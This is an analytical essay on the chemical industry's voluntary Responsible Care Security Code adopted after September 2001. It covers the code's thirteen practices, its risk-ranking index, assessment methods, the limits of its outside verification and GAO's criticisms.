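# The Responsible Care Security Code: what a voluntary chemical industry code secured after 9/11

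## The chemical industry and its trade association in 2001

The Responsible Care Security Code is a set of thirteen security management practices for chemical companies. The American Chemistry Council (ACC), the trade association of the large chemical manufacturers in the United States, adopted it in June 2002, nine months after the attacks of 11 September 2001, and made it a condition of membership. No federal law at the time explicitly required chemical plants to guard against attack, so the code largely took the place of regulation for ACC's members. Companies outside the association, which ran most of the sites that held dangerous chemicals, did not have to follow it.

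### Who held the dangerous chemicals

The federal register of these sites grew out of a 1984 accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, that released a cloud of methyl isocyanate. The Senate Committee on Environment and Public Works, in *Chemical Security Act of 2002* (2002), put the toll at more than 2,000 deaths and hundreds of thousands of injuries. Congress responded with an emergency planning law in 1986 and with Clean Air Act amendments on accidental releases in 1990. Under section 112(r) of the amended act, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) listed 140 toxic and flammable chemicals and set a threshold amount for each.

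A site that holds more than the threshold amount in one process, meaning a single vessel or a group of connected ones, must assess what a release would do beyond its fence, run a programme to prevent accidents and prepare an emergency response. It must describe all this in a risk management plan (RMP) filed with EPA. The first plans were due on 21 June 1999. The rule covered about 15,000 sites, called RMP facilities.

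The fullest public account of them from the period is GAO's *Homeland Security* (2003), a report by the General Accounting Office, the audit office of Congress. It includes EPA's breakdown of the regulated processes by industry:

| Sector | Processes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Farming, farm supply, fertilizer and pesticides | 6,317 | 31% |
| Chemical manufacturing | 3,803 | 18% |
| Water supply and wastewater treatment | 3,753 | 18% |
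| Energy production, transport and sale | 3,038 | 15% |
| Food and beverage manufacture and storage, including cold stores | 2,366 | 11% |
| Chemical warehousing | 318 | 2% |
| Other (pulp mills, steel mills, cement works and so on) | 1,075 | 5% |
| Total | 20,670 | 100% |

These are counts of processes, and some sites run more than one, so the shares only roughly show who owned the 15,000 facilities. The farm row also includes some manufacturers because it covers fertilizer and pesticide production. Even so, chemical manufacturing proper accounted for fewer than one process in five. The rest belonged to organizations that store or use hazardous chemicals for other work: farm retailers, refineries, food companies with ammonia refrigeration, and towns that treat their water with chlorine. ACC's members owned or operated about 1,000 of the sites.

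The Blue Plains wastewater plant in Washington, DC, was among the quickest to react to the attacks. It moved 900 tons of liquid chlorine and sulfur dioxide off its site, at night and under guard, and sped up a plan to replace chlorine gas with bleach. Senator Barbara Boxer described these steps at a hearing in November 2001, whose record the Senate Committee on Environment and Public Works published as *Chemical Security Act, S. 1602* (2003). She said a single 90-ton tanker of either chemical could spread a lethal cloud over a ten-mile radius if it ruptured.

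The rule requires every RMP facility with toxic chemicals to make an estimate of that kind. The operator takes the largest amount of a toxic chemical held in any one vessel or pipe, assumes that it all escapes, estimates how far the gas could travel and counts the people who live within that range. EPA calls this area the vulnerable zone. At 123 facilities in 24 states, the zone held more than a million residents. Roughly 700 facilities, including these 123, had more than 100,000 people in range, and about 3,000 had more than 10,000.

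The counts are upper estimates for an accident. GAO judged that the worst-case calculations overstate the harm because they leave out the cause of the release and any safety features that might limit its consequences. They count the residents who could be exposed and do not forecast casualties. The figures could be too low for an attack, because the rule covers a release from a single vessel, and an attacker who breached several at once might cause a larger release than the plan describes. The counts also exclude sites that keep their stocks below the threshold, and EPA had not examined whether any of those were at high risk.

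### The gap in federal law

In 1999 the Agency for Toxic Substances and Disease Registry, a federal health agency, rated security at chemical plants from fair to very poor. It found barge terminals that anyone could walk onto and chemical rail cars parked near houses. ACC disputed the finding because the agency had sampled only two communities, and GAO also described it as a study of two communities. In April 2000 the Justice Department concluded that the risk of terrorists trying to cause an industrial chemical release was "both real and credible", reasoning that attacking an existing plant would be easier than building a weapon of mass destruction.

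In 1999 Congress restricted public access to the worst-case data, fearing that terrorists would find it on the internet, and ordered the Justice Department to study how vulnerable chemical plants were. It did not require the plants to take any measures against attackers. Commercial nuclear power plants, by contrast, already had to keep physical barriers and a trained guard force and to stage mock attacks.

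Some existing rules touched on security. Sites that handled hazardous waste had to post warning signs and either watch the area around the clock or fence it and control the gates. EPA estimated that these rules covered only about 21 percent of RMP facilities and said they were meant to keep out trespassers and wanderers. Workplace and clean-air rules on accidents could also limit the damage from an attack by leading sites to hold smaller stocks, install better sensors and rehearse emergency plans. New Jersey had seen that many sites would cut their stocks to fall below a rule's threshold. When the state's accident-prevention programme started in 1988, it covered 575 water treatment plants that used chlorine. Within three years, 375 of them had cut their stocks below the threshold and another 100 had stopped using chlorine, according to the state's environment commissioner, Robert Shinn.

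EPA thought it might already have the power to demand more. The Clean Air Act defines an accidental release as an "unanticipated emission", and plant operators arguably do not anticipate a release caused by terrorists. On that reading, EPA could rewrite the RMP rule so that every hazard assessment also covered attacks, or it could rely on the act's general duty clause, which requires operators to identify hazards and prevent releases. The clause has no threshold amounts, so it covers small stocks too, and EPA could have applied it through guidance without a new regulation. But the clause sets no specific standard. EPA normally bases one on industry practice, and there was hardly any established practice for protecting plants against terrorists.

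There were serious arguments against EPA's reading of the Clean Air Act's general duty clause. A terrorist attack is deliberate, which makes it awkward to call the result an accident. The clause also applies "in the same manner and to the same extent" as the equivalent clause in workplace safety law, and the Department of Labor did not believe that its clause covered terrorism. The Justice Department also objected that the Clean Air Act gave too little protection to sensitive information about a plant's weak points. GAO found EPA's reading reasonable but agreed that a company could challenge it. EPA decided not to risk litigation. It concluded that Congress should pass a law for the purpose, and in the meantime it encouraged companies to act voluntarily.

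### Responsible Care before the attacks

ACC was better placed than most trade associations to turn encouragement into an obligation, because its members already had to follow Responsible Care, the chemical industry's programme for safety, health and the environment. ACC dates the programme's adoption to 1988, when the association was called the Chemical Manufacturers Association. According to Jennifer Nash's *Industry Codes of Practice*, a chapter published by the National Academies, the launch and the board's vote to make the programme a condition of membership both took place in 1989. By November 2001 ACC had 180 members, including Dow and DuPont.

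The programme consisted of six codes of management practices:

- community awareness and emergency preparedness, which had plants inform their neighbours and plan for emergencies with them
- pollution prevention
- employee health and safety
- process safety, which dealt with fires, explosions and accidental releases
- distribution, which covered the transport of chemicals
- product stewardship, which followed a product from its design to its disposal

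None of the six codes was devoted to security. The codes specified what companies should manage and left them to decide how well to manage it. The distribution code, for example, called for risk reduction measures "appropriate to the risk level", and each company judged what was appropriate.

Trade associations depend on dues from firms that are free to leave, so it is odd for one to police its members. Nash attributes the choice to the firms' shared reputation. After Bhopal, the public blamed the whole industry for any one company's failures, polls showed that many people thought the industry had no self-control, and the largest firms had the most to lose. A code that improved conduct, or at least appeared to, might win back some trust and hold off further regulation.

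Checking was weak at first. Companies scored their own progress each year under a system called Practice-in-Place, with no deadline, and only the consultant who added up the results knew how any single member was doing. The board gradually tightened the system. In 1996 it set a deadline of the end of 1999 for members to have every practice in place, and it let one of its committees see which members lagged. Board members and staff then pressed these firms to do more. Some reportedly resigned, although ACC maintained that it had never expelled anyone. From 1998 each company had to set at least one performance goal and report on it publicly. In June 2000 the board decided to rank the members from 1 to 191 on parts of their performance and circulate the ranking among them.

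Outside review was available from 1994, but members could decline it. A consultant hired by ACC led a team of industry managers and outsiders, including someone from the local community, who interviewed staff and walked around the plant. The team checked whether a company had, for example, a written plan for transport accidents, but did not test whether the plan worked. The company owned the resulting report and chose who saw it. About half the members had gone through such a review by July 2000. The one large comparison of toxic releases found that Responsible Care members had improved no faster than similar chemical firms.

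In 2001 ACC had rules that companies had to follow as a condition of membership, and some experience of pressing members that fell behind, but it had little independent knowledge of what its members did.

### From September 2001 to the adoption of the code

Several years before the attacks, ACC had raised the possibility that terrorists might target chemical plants, as Bulk Transporter reported in *ACC builds on earlier security commitments* (2002). Industry security specialists had also spent about a year drafting a set of guidelines, which they revised after 11 September. In October 2001 ACC published the *Site Security Guidelines for the U.S. Chemical Industry* jointly with the Chlorine Institute and the Synthetic Organic Chemical Manufacturers Association (SOCMA), whose members are mostly small specialty producers. The document covered risk assessment, prevention, training, crisis management,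 and physical and computer security. The practices it suggested were voluntary, and plant managers could adapt them to their sites.

ACC asked every member to pass the guidelines on to its customers and to those customers' own customers. It also sent them to 20 state chemical councils and the 60 companies and associations in its partner network, and made them available to the 20,000 companies registered with its emergency hotline. Frederick Webber, ACC's president, told the Senate Committee on Environment and Public Works that no document on ACC's website had ever drawn more visits or downloads. This suggests interest in the guidelines but doesn't show how many plants changed anything. Webber also listed steps that many member companies had taken since the attacks, such as hiring more guards, moving rail tank cars inside the fence and checking the backgrounds of contractors.

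Senator Jon Corzine's Chemical Security Act, then pending in the Senate, would have had EPA and other agencies identify high-priority sites and write binding security rules for them. Webber told the senators that he supported the goal but that the bill seemed "to prescribe a cure before any diagnosis has been made", and he urged the government to finish the Justice Department's study first. Corzine, a former Wall Street executive, drew on his experience of an industry that combined self-regulation with outside rules. He replied that voluntary standards were desirable but offered little protection against the least careful firms. The Justice Department delivered an interim report in May 2002, nearly two years late. It was based on visits to 11 plants, and its results were classified. The final report had still not appeared by March 2003.

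The board of the American Chemistry Council (ACC) began work on a security code in January 2002, according to the council's later testimony to the Senate. By 8 February, the trade magazine ISHN had reported in *Chemical companies to boost security* (2002) that better security programmes were now mandatory for ACC's members and that a formal code would follow by June. Under the outline, which was already fixed, members would rank their sites, assess the weak points, make improvements and have outsiders confirm them. While drafting the code, ACC consulted federal agencies, emergency services and the community panels that met at its members' plants.

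The association later said that its board acted "without waiting for government direction". Judging by what ACC's own staff wrote at the time, concern about what the government might do also played a part. In *Terrorism. Industry prevention and the Chemical Weapons Convention*, a paper she gave for ACC in Norway that summer, Marybeth Kelliher (2002) said that intelligence agencies and independent analysts thought the risk to the industry was very low. She called the threat of overreaction by government and the public "very real" and pointed to the hundred or so homeland security bills already before Congress. This fits Nash's view of why industries write codes, though one staff paper is not enough to establish why the board acted.

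Kelliher dates the board's adoption of the Security Code to 4 June 2002. Two days later, the trade press reported the adoption and a second vote, to overhaul Responsible Care as a whole. The overhaul would replace self-scored Practice-in-Place reports with certification of each company's management system, but certification did not at first cover security. ACC set up separate reporting and a separate timetable for the Security Code, giving members until 30 June 2005 to put all thirteen practices in place.

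## What the Security Code required of member companies

In July 2002, a month after adopting the code, the American Chemistry Council (ACC) published its *Implementation Guide for Responsible Care Security Code of Management Practices*, a manual of about 300 pages for the plant managers who would carry out the code. It contains the thirteen practices, a timetable and a method for ranking sites by urgency. Most of the other pages are optional advice. They list strategies that a company might try and reproduce extracts from chemical companies' security policies, from which ACC removed the companies' names.

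The code required each member to run a "risk-based security management system" for its people, property, products, processes and information, at every stage of a chemical's life from design and purchasing to transport, use and disposal. The guide covers only US sites where a company made, stored, processed or handled chemicals, including laboratories and pilot plants. It does not cover offices or transport outside the plant. ACC planned to issue separate guidance on distribution and computer security later in 2002.

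### The thirteen practices

ACC numbered the practices in a single list. The table below groups them by function, and its last column lists what an outsider with full access to a company could have confirmed about each.

| Function | Practice and its number | What the company had to do | What an outsider could confirm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direction | Leadership commitment (1) | Publish security policies, provide enough qualified staff and money, and hold people accountable | That a policy exists |
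| Analysis and protection | Analysis of threats, vulnerabilities and consequences (2) | Rank its sites and study them by an accepted method, then repeat the study periodically | That it finished the study on time by an approved method |
| | Security measures (3) | Develop and install measures in proportion to the risks | That the measures it chose are in place |
| | Information and cyber security (4) | Recognize that protecting information is a critical part of security | Almost nothing |
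| People and partners | Training, drills and guidance (6) | Train employees, contractors and others | That training and drills took place |
| | Communications (7) | Exchange information with neighbours, customers and officials while protecting sensitive details | That some exchange took place |
| Response | Security threats (8) | Evaluate threats, respond to them and report them | That a procedure exists |
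| | Security incidents (9) | Investigate incidents and correct what went wrong | That an investigation followed an incident |
| Checking | Documentation (5) | Keep written records of its security programmes and procedures | That the records exist |
| | Audits (10) | Audit its own programmes and follow up the findings | That an audit took place |
| | Third-party verification (11) | Have an outsider confirm that the promised physical measures are in place | That the confirmation took place on time |
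| Upkeep | Management of change (12) | Review security when staff, equipment or processes change | That a review procedure exists |
| | Continuous improvement (13) | Set goals, track performance and correct faults | That goals and records exist |

Only practices 2, 3 and 11 had their own deadlines. These covered assessing vulnerabilities, installing security measures and having an outsider confirm the measures, and it was clear whether a company had met each date. The other ten practices shared a final deadline of 30 June 2005, and none included a quantity. Practice 10 required audits but set no interval between them, and practice 6 required drills but set no number. The word "appropriate" qualified the duties in practices 6, 7 and 8, as it had in the older distribution code, and each company again judged what was appropriate.

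Practice 4 was the weakest of the thirteen because a company could satisfy its wording just by agreeing with it. In the accompanying explanation, ACC went further, writing that companies would apply the whole code to their computer systems and suggesting steps such as new controls on access to the systems that run a plant. But it marked the cyber security chapter as still under development, and outside verifiers did not have to check companies' cyber security work.

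The list gives companies a routine to follow but does not specify the results they must achieve. William Wayman, who directed security services at a consulting firm, described the practices to plant managers as starting points in SecurityInfoWatch's *Protecting Chemical Plants from Catastrophic Failures, Part 2* (2005), and warned against treating them as a complete security plan. ACC updated the code in 2021, and the version in the American Chemistry Council's *Responsible Care Security Code* has a shorter list of ten practices.

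### The Security Risk Index

Members could not study all their sites at once, so ACC had them rank the sites first. The ranking was due in June 2002, the month the board adopted the code, and each company then reported to ACC that it had finished.

The RMP rule sorts regulated processes into three programme levels. Any site with a process at one of the two higher levels, which carry heavier duties, received a Security Risk Index score that placed it in Tier 1, 2 or 3. All other sites started in Tier 4.

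To calculate the index, managers took the worst attack they could envisage on each regulated process and rated it from 1 to 4 on three factors:

SRI = D + S + A

D is the difficulty of the attack, S is its severity and A is the attractiveness of the target. A process could score from 3 to 12, and a facility's score was that of its highest-scoring process.

| Score | Difficulty | Severity: people in range of a toxic release | Severity: people in range of a fire or explosion | Attractiveness |
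|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Several trained people would have to coordinate their actions and get past several independent layers of protection | Up to 1,000 | Up to 100 | Limited local concern |
| 2 | A small, well-equipped group, or an insider, would need access to a restricted area | 1,000 to 10,000 | 100 to 1,000 | Local evacuations or disruption |
| 3 | A small, well-equipped group would not need access to a restricted area | 10,000 to 100,000 | 1,000 to 10,000 | Regional disruption or extensive property damage |
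| 4 | One person with readily available equipment could do it | 100,000 or more | 10,000 or more | National disruption, or a site next to a major landmark |

On the difficulty scale, an easy attack scores 4 and a hard one scores 1, so a higher total means a more urgent site. The population figures came from estimates that companies had already made for their risk management plans.

ACC worked through an example of a facility with four processes:

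| Process | Hazard | D | S | A | SRI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Flammable chemical in a tank, in an area without security | 3 | 2 | 2 | 7 |
| 2 | Toxic chemical in a spherical tank, in a highly secured area | 1 | 4 | 2 | 7 |
| 3 | Highly toxic chemical in a tank | 2 | 4 | 2 | 8 |
| 4 | Highly toxic chemical that could escape through a chemical reaction | 4 | 4 | 3 | 11 |

Process 4 has the highest score, 11, so the facility has an index of 11 and belongs in Tier 1. The other three processes don't affect the result, so a plant with four processes that each scored 11 would get the same index.

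Processes 1 and 2 both score 7, although an attack on Process 1 could reach between 100 and 1,000 people and an attack on Process 2 could reach at least 100,000. The scores are equal because Process 2 would be much harder to attack, and two points on the difficulty scale offset a population at least a hundred times larger. If the two processes had been at separate sites, those sites would have ranked equally.

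Each step in the index's severity score stands for roughly ten times as many people, so one extra point for ease of attack raises the total as much as multiplying the population by ten. The index would therefore rank sites by expected harm only if each step in ease of attack, and each step in attractiveness, made a successful attack about ten times as likely.

ACC offered no evidence for such a ratio and would have struggled to find any. The security consultants Moore and Stanton (2004) pointed out in *Risk Decision-Making for Chemical Process Security* that a safety engineer can look up how often a type of flange fails, but no comparable record exists for terrorist attacks on a particular plant. They also noticed a bias in the opposite direction. A site where many people could die is also a more attractive target, so screening by both consequences and attractiveness in effect counts possible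 casualties twice. This made little difference in ACC's example, because Processes 1, 2 and 3 all score 2 for attractiveness.

The severity scale also stopped at 100,000 people, so a site with that many in range got the same severity score as any of the 123 facilities whose worst case could reach more than a million. Managers rated the difficulty of an attack before anyone had properly studied the site's defences. A company that overrated its own security could therefore have ranked a dangerous site too low.

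### Tiers and deadlines

The tier determined when a site had to complete each stage of the work:

| Tier | Finish the assessment by | Install the measures by | Complete outside verification by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 31 December 2002 | 31 December 2003 | 31 March 2003 as printed; 31 March 2004 under the guide's own rule |
| 2 | 30 June 2003 | 30 June 2004 | 30 September 2004 |
| 3 | 31 December 2003 | 31 December 2004 | 31 March 2005 |
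| 4 | 31 December 2003 (modified assessment) | 31 December 2004 | No verification |

ACC's timetable sets the Tier 1 verification date nine months before the deadline for installing the measures being verified. The date is almost certainly a misprint. Elsewhere in the guide, ACC gave companies three months after each tier's installation deadline to complete verification, and the dates for Tiers 2 and 3 follow that rule. Under the same rule, the Tier 1 verification date would be 31 March 2004.

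Each step down from Tier 1 to Tier 3 gave a site six more months. A site that belonged in Tier 1 but was placed in Tier 3 still had to do the same full assessment and meet the same requirements, but a year later. That delay would matter if an attack came during the year, but the added risk was limited. Because the score only set the order of work, a crude method was defensible, and managers could apply it within weeks using figures they already had.

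The ranking mattered more at companies that used it for other purposes. Moore and Stanton describe a company that defined four classes of hypothetical attacker and matched them to the tiers, so a site's tier determined what kind of attack it should be able to resist. A low score there could mean weaker protection as well as a later deadline, so the trade-off between difficulty and population could affect how well the company protected people nearby.

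Tier 4 was different because it changed the duty itself. These sites needed only a modified assessment and no outside verification, since ACC expected no consequences beyond the fence from a release, a theft or contaminated products. To catch sites that the RMP data missed, ACC had companies look at Tier 4 again by September 2002 and decide whether any site should move up. They could consider:

- whether the site held materials that someone could misuse for weapons or illegal drugs, or hazardous chemicals in amounts below the RMP threshold that could still injure people outside
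- whether a release could seriously harm people at nearby homes, schools, hospitals or businesses
- whether an attacker could strike several pieces of equipment at once, which the accident scenarios did not assume

Companies relied on engineering judgement for this and did not have to model how a gas cloud would spread.

ACC called the schedule aggressive, and it was faster than the schedule for the older Responsible Care codes, which had existed for about a decade before their final deadline at the end of 1999. Even so, the most urgent sites had until the end of 2003, more than two years after the attacks, to install their measures.

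Companies reported their own progress against the deadlines for assessments, measures and verification. ACC was still developing the forms in July 2002, but it had decided that the company's Responsible Care coordinator and its executive contact, the senior manager who dealt with the association, would both sign each report. They would also sign a statement on all thirteen practices halfway through the period and another at its end. The guide's reporting rules contain no penalty for missing a deadline, so only the general requirement that members follow the code backed the dates.

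### How a vulnerability assessment worked

ACC let companies choose between two assessment methods, one from Sandia National Laboratories, a federal research centre with long experience of protecting nuclear weapons, and one from the Center for Chemical Process Safety (CCPS), part of the American Institute of Chemical Engineers. Companies could also use any other method that CCPS found equivalent.

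To obtain that finding, a company submitted its method to CCPS, which compared it with published criteria and charged for the time this took. Three company methods had passed by July 2002. AIChE's *Security Vulnerability Analysis*, a web page last updated in 2020, has a longer list, with three methods from trade associations and nine developed for particular companies or groups of users, including one for distributors of farm chemicals. CCPS checked the design of each method but not the assessments that companies then carried out with it.

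Sandia restricted its full workbook to organizations that signed an agreement, but the Justice Department published an overview in November 2002, the National Institute of Justice's *A Method to Assess the Vulnerability of U.S. Chemical Facilities* (2002). The method treats risk as a function of three quantities: the severity of an event (S), the likelihood that someone will attempt the attack (LA) and the likelihood that the attempt will succeed (LAS). It has twelve steps:

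1. Screening: managers decide which event they want to prevent, such as a release that spreads beyond the site, and whether its consequences justify an assessment.
2. Project definition: a trained facilitator sets the schedule and picks a team. This is often the group that has already studied how the process could fail by accident, with a security specialist added.
3. Facility description: the facilitator collects site plans, shift patterns, entry procedures and details of the control system, and identifies the activities where an attack would matter most.
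4. Severity: the facilitator defines the severity levels and assigns one to each event.
5. Threats: the facilitator describes the groups that might attack and estimates LA for each.
6. Priorities: the facilitator combines LA and S into a single rating and selects the scenarios that need detailed study.
7. Preparation: the facilitator defines what counts as a high or low LAS at this site and adapts the table that converts the ratings into a level of risk.
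8. Site survey: the team tours the plant and corrects the information collected so far.
9. Effectiveness: for each priority scenario, the team lists the existing protections, estimates LAS and notes the weak points.
10. Risk: the team combines its estimates into a risk level for each scenario.
11. Recommendations: the team proposes changes, estimates the risk again as if they were in place and compares the two results.
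12. Report: the facilitator writes up the findings for management.

The screening step in this method gives more weight to population than ACC's index does. It first sorts sites into four levels by the number of people a toxic release could affect, using almost the same bands as ACC's severity scale, and then accounts for factors such as how easily an attacker could reach or recognize the target. A site that held only Process 2 from ACC's example would start at the highest level, however strong its defences were.

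The approved methods differed in detail but shared the same core steps, which Moore and Stanton list as describing what needs protecting, identifying the threats, finding the weak points, estimating the risk, ranking it and evaluating ways to reduce it. They stress that the estimates are qualitative and rest on the team's best judgement. In the steps above, each site also adapts its own tables for likelihood and risk, so the scales depend on judgement too.

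One of the unnamed companies whose documents ACC reproduced used assessment teams of five to eight members, with security staff making up no more than a third. The team leader came from outside the unit under review. Interviews took three or four days, and rating the risks took about as long. The leader then had four weeks to produce a first draft. The company warned that studies were difficult to compare because the ratings depended on who was on the team. This was a serious limit for a trade association with hundreds of sites to follow. Even if ACC had collected every assessment, a "high" risk at one plant might not have meant the same as at another.

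### What the code left to each company

The assessment produced a list of weak points and possible remedies, and the company chose among the remedies. Practice 3 required measures "commensurate with risks", but the company itself estimated those risks and decided which of them it could accept. In the sample method above, managers weighed the cost of each measure against the risk it would remove, and by approving the final summary they acknowledged the remaining risks. The code did not require anyone outside the company to agree with that judgement. Outside verifiers confirmed only that the physical measures the company had selected were in place.

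ACC's code left the choice of measures open, and there are good reasons for this. A pilot plant, a chlorine storage site and a large petrochemical complex need different protection, and a fixed list of fences and cameras would waste money at some sites and fall short at others. Moore and Stanton make this case, arguing that there is no uniform way to secure a chemical plant. But the code also set no required result, such as the kind of attacker that every Tier 1 site must be able to stop, though it could have done so and still let companies choose their measures.

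Moore and Stanton recognized that protecting against an armed group is very different from protecting against one dishonest employee, and that without a government standard each company had to choose which to prepare for and justify its choice. They recommended that companies write down the attacker they assumed and use that assumption at all their sites. This would make each company's decisions consistent, but two companies with similar tanks in the same town could still prepare for different attackers and both comply with the code. In March 2003, GAO listed choosing measures that match the level of risk among the challenges the industry still faced.

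The code also let companies decide whether to adopt inherently safer processes, which remove or reduce the hazard itself. The Blue Plains plant did this when it replaced chlorine gas with bleach. The National Institute of Justice noted that holding less of a hazardous material reduces the severity of an attack and may also make the site a less attractive target. The most common way to make an attack less likely to succeed was to add protection against particular attacks.

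ACC worded this part of practice 3 in two ways. The formal list of practices required companies to take into account "inherently safer approaches to process design". The chapter on the practice instead listed "process design, material substitution" and various controls, although its explanation still mentioned inherently safer approaches. The difference had little practical effect, because neither version required a company to adopt a safer process or explain why it had rejected one.

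The guide's optional advice did not fill these gaps. ACC stated that its sample strategies and documents were "in no way intended to establish a standard, legal obligation, or preferred option". A company could copy them, change them or use something else, and ACC gave no warranty that they were accurate or complete.

That disclaimer may also have mattered outside the association, because EPA normally based its standard under the Clean Air Act's general duty clause on industry practice. If the largest chemical companies had agreed on a recommended level of protection, EPA could have tried to hold other firms to it, including those that had never joined ACC. It is unclear whether ACC intended this. EPA could still have cited the thirteen practices as evidence that responsible companies assess their vulnerabilities, but the practices did not specify how much protection was enough.

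## What outside verifiers checked and what they did not

Of the thirteen practices, only Practice 11 required companies to have outsiders check their work. The American Chemistry Council had never included such a requirement in a Responsible Care code before, and in July 2002 it had no sample documents from members to show how to carry out a verification.

### The one-time check of physical measures

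The duty applied to sites in Tiers 1, 2 and 3. Offices usually fell outside it, unless the company used a distributed control system, the computer network that runs a plant's equipment. A verification went as follows:

1. The company finished its vulnerability assessment and decided which physical improvements to make.
2. It chose a verifier, preferably while it was still considering the options.
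3. It installed the measures.
4. Within three months of the installation deadline for that tier, the verifier confirmed that the measures were in place.
5. The company wrote down who had done the check, when, and what the verifier had broadly concluded. It then reported its progress to ACC.

The verifier did not have to sign anything or fill in a form. A company could ask for a written statement, but ACC accepted the company's own note if it was detailed enough for the company to vouch for what it reported.

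Companies could choose as a verifier any independent person or body that they believed their neighbours and employees would find credible. ACC suggested firefighters, police, state emergency planners, officials of security agencies, security consultants and insurance auditors, and said that members of a plant's community panel might join them. It advised companies to consider a candidate's expertise, reputation and ability to keep secrets. It also told them to be very cautious about using someone they already paid for other work, such as consulting, but did not forbid it.

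The required check covered things like fences, cameras and gates. A company could also ask the verifier to look at routines such as how staff wore badges, escorted visitors, controlled keys or searched packages. ACC excluded computer security, the security of suppliers, customers and transport, and changes to manufacturing processes, such as replacing chlorine with something safer. It also excluded anything a site installed after its one verification.

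For the excluded areas, the code relied on companies to audit themselves under practice 10. ACC's optional advice suggested that auditors interview staff, test whether security equipment worked and follow up faults found in the previous audit. One company's policy, reproduced by ACC, listed nine subjects for review, including the guard force, the perimeter and information security. But a company could design its audit differently, and practice 10 did not require it to show the results to an outsider.

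### ACC's reasons for the limits

ACC gave four reasons for limiting verification to physical measures. Information about chemical processes was commercially sensitive, and few outsiders had the expertise to judge a process change. Checking only visible equipment would let more kinds of people serve as verifiers. The stakeholders ACC had consulted while drafting the code had also generally agreed to the limit.

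The concern about secrecy was partly justified, because a vulnerability assessment is in effect a list of ways to attack a plant, and every extra reader increases the risk of a leak. But ACC already told companies to pick verifiers who could protect sensitive information, and Sandia handled a similar problem by having readers of its workbook sign an agreement. A company could have let a verifier read the assessment on site under the same kind of agreement.

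Scarce expertise is a good reason not to ask a fire captain to approve a redesigned reactor, but a weaker one for limiting what a verifier could say about fences and cameras. Police officers and security consultants, both on ACC's list, could have judged whether a fence was in the right place or a camera covered the right gate. ACC's rules did not call for verifiers to assess which measures a site needed, and ACC gave no separate reason for this. Its four reasons explain only why the check was limited to physical measures.

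ACC had a practical reason to want a larger pool of verifiers. Its members had about 1,000 RMP facilities, and each tier had only three months after its installation deadline to finish verification. If every site had needed an expert reviewer, many might have missed the deadline. But ACC could have required an expert opinion only at Tier 1 sites and kept the simple check for the others.

Stakeholders' views are harder to weigh, because ACC's guide did not identify who had agreed and only ACC's own summary of the meetings is available. According to that summary, stakeholders accepted that verification could be limited to physical measures, but ACC did not report that they agreed to leave the adequacy of those measures unexamined. They had also consistently told ACC that outside verification would be important to the credibility of any security system.

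ACC also emphasized credibility in its list of the benefits of verification. It expected verification to reassure employees and neighbours, bring plants closer to local emergency services, and give companies partners who could help them communicate with the government and the public after an incident. It mentioned that plants might receive valuable advice from emergency services, but did not list finding faults in a company's assessment as a benefit.

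### How a site could pass with its main weakness open

A hypothetical Tier 2 plant keeps chlorine in a tank near the middle of the site. Full rail cars of chlorine also wait on a siding outside the main fence, sometimes overnight. The assessment team uses an approved method and studies the tank carefully but overlooks the siding. It recommends a higher fence, cameras around the tank, a card reader on the gate and a lock on the valve house, and the company installs all four. The local fire chief walks around with the list and finds all four in place. The company records his name, the date and the result, and tells ACC that the site has completed verification.

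Suppose a small group originally had an 80 percent chance of causing a large release at either the tank or the siding, and the four measures cut the chance at the tank to 20 percent but left it unchanged at the siding. Attackers who have watched the plant will choose the siding, so the plant is no better protected against them than before. If attackers pick one of the two places at random, their average chance of success falls from 80 to 50 percent. In both cases, the verification record shows that the company installed the four measures it promised.

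The plant in this example has complied with the code. Its team used an approved method, but nobody outside the company had to review how they used it. The fire chief might have noticed the rail cars, and ACC encouraged companies to ask verifiers for suggestions, but the plant would still have passed if its managers had ignored him. The code measured each company against its own promises, so a shorter list was easier to complete. If the team had recommended only the lock, installing it would have been enough.

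The oversight is a realistic one, since some members had moved their rail tank cars inside the fence only after the attacks.

### GAO's criticism

GAO found in March 2003 that the code did not require verifiers to check that a company had conducted its assessment properly or that its measures adequately addressed the risks. Companies had to send ACC periodic updates, but ACC did not verify them or evaluate whether a site's measures were adequate. GAO concluded that neither federal oversight nor third-party verification ensured that the industry's assessments were adequate and that companies made the necessary corrections.

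In January 2006 GAO, by then called the Government Accountability Office, repeated its criticism of site verification almost word for word. The deadlines for assessment, installation and verification had all passed in the meantime, but the verifiers' task had not changed. GAO now qualified its criticism by noting that Responsible Care also required periodic independent audits of members, which included assessing their security programmes and whether they had carried out corrective actions.

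### Certification of management systems

The audits that GAO mentioned were part of the certification scheme of June 2002, which at first left out the Security Code. ACC said in its guide that it would consider extending the scheme to the code when it reviewed the code, which it had to do within two years. By April 2005 GAO was describing a new requirement that independent auditors certify members' management systems, and it said the audits would confirm that companies had security programmes and processes.

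Debra Phillips, who managed Responsible Care at ACC, explained the reasons for certification in the magazine *Quality Digest* in 2006. In 1988, 87 percent of Responsible Care went beyond legal requirements, but by 2002 only 25 percent did because regulation had caught up. Performance had levelled off in some areas, and people outside the industry were calling for independent oversight. Some members feared certification would turn the programme into paperwork. Others argued that management systems had not demonstrably improved performance anywhere, or objected to the cost during a downturn. Despite these objections, a majority accepted the change.

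Companies could choose between two standards. The Responsible Care Management System (RCMS) repeats a cycle of planning, acting, checking and correcting, and includes security elements that the American Chemistry Council (ACC) adopted after the attacks. RC14001 extends ISO 14001, the international standard for environmental management, to health, safety and security, and adds 27 requirements. One is that companies consider security vulnerability when they identify their risks. ACC's *Responsible Care® 14001 Technical Specification* (2005) has 24 pages. The requirements that auditors test take up 12 of them and cover security along with all the other subjects of Responsible Care.

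The trade magazine Adhesives Mag described one such audit, at the chemical company Momentive. The audit covered the headquarters in Columbus, Ohio, and focused on six plants. At each site an independent auditor interviewed staff, reviewed processes on the plant floor and checked documents. Karen Koster, Momentive's executive for environment, health and safety, said that sites had to share figures on emissions and permit compliance, and that the audit also reviewed safety incidents, community outreach and emergency response. Because the audit covered so many subjects, an auditor could spend only part of the time on security.

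Certification filled part of the gap that GAO had identified. An auditor could check whether a company had a procedure for identifying vulnerabilities, whether staff followed it and whether managers had corrected known faults. At the invented chlorine plant, an auditor would have been more likely than the fire chief to discover the siding, because the auditor could ask how the team had drawn up its list of targets. But the standard required the company to consider its vulnerabilities, and a company could do that and still reach a poor conclusion.

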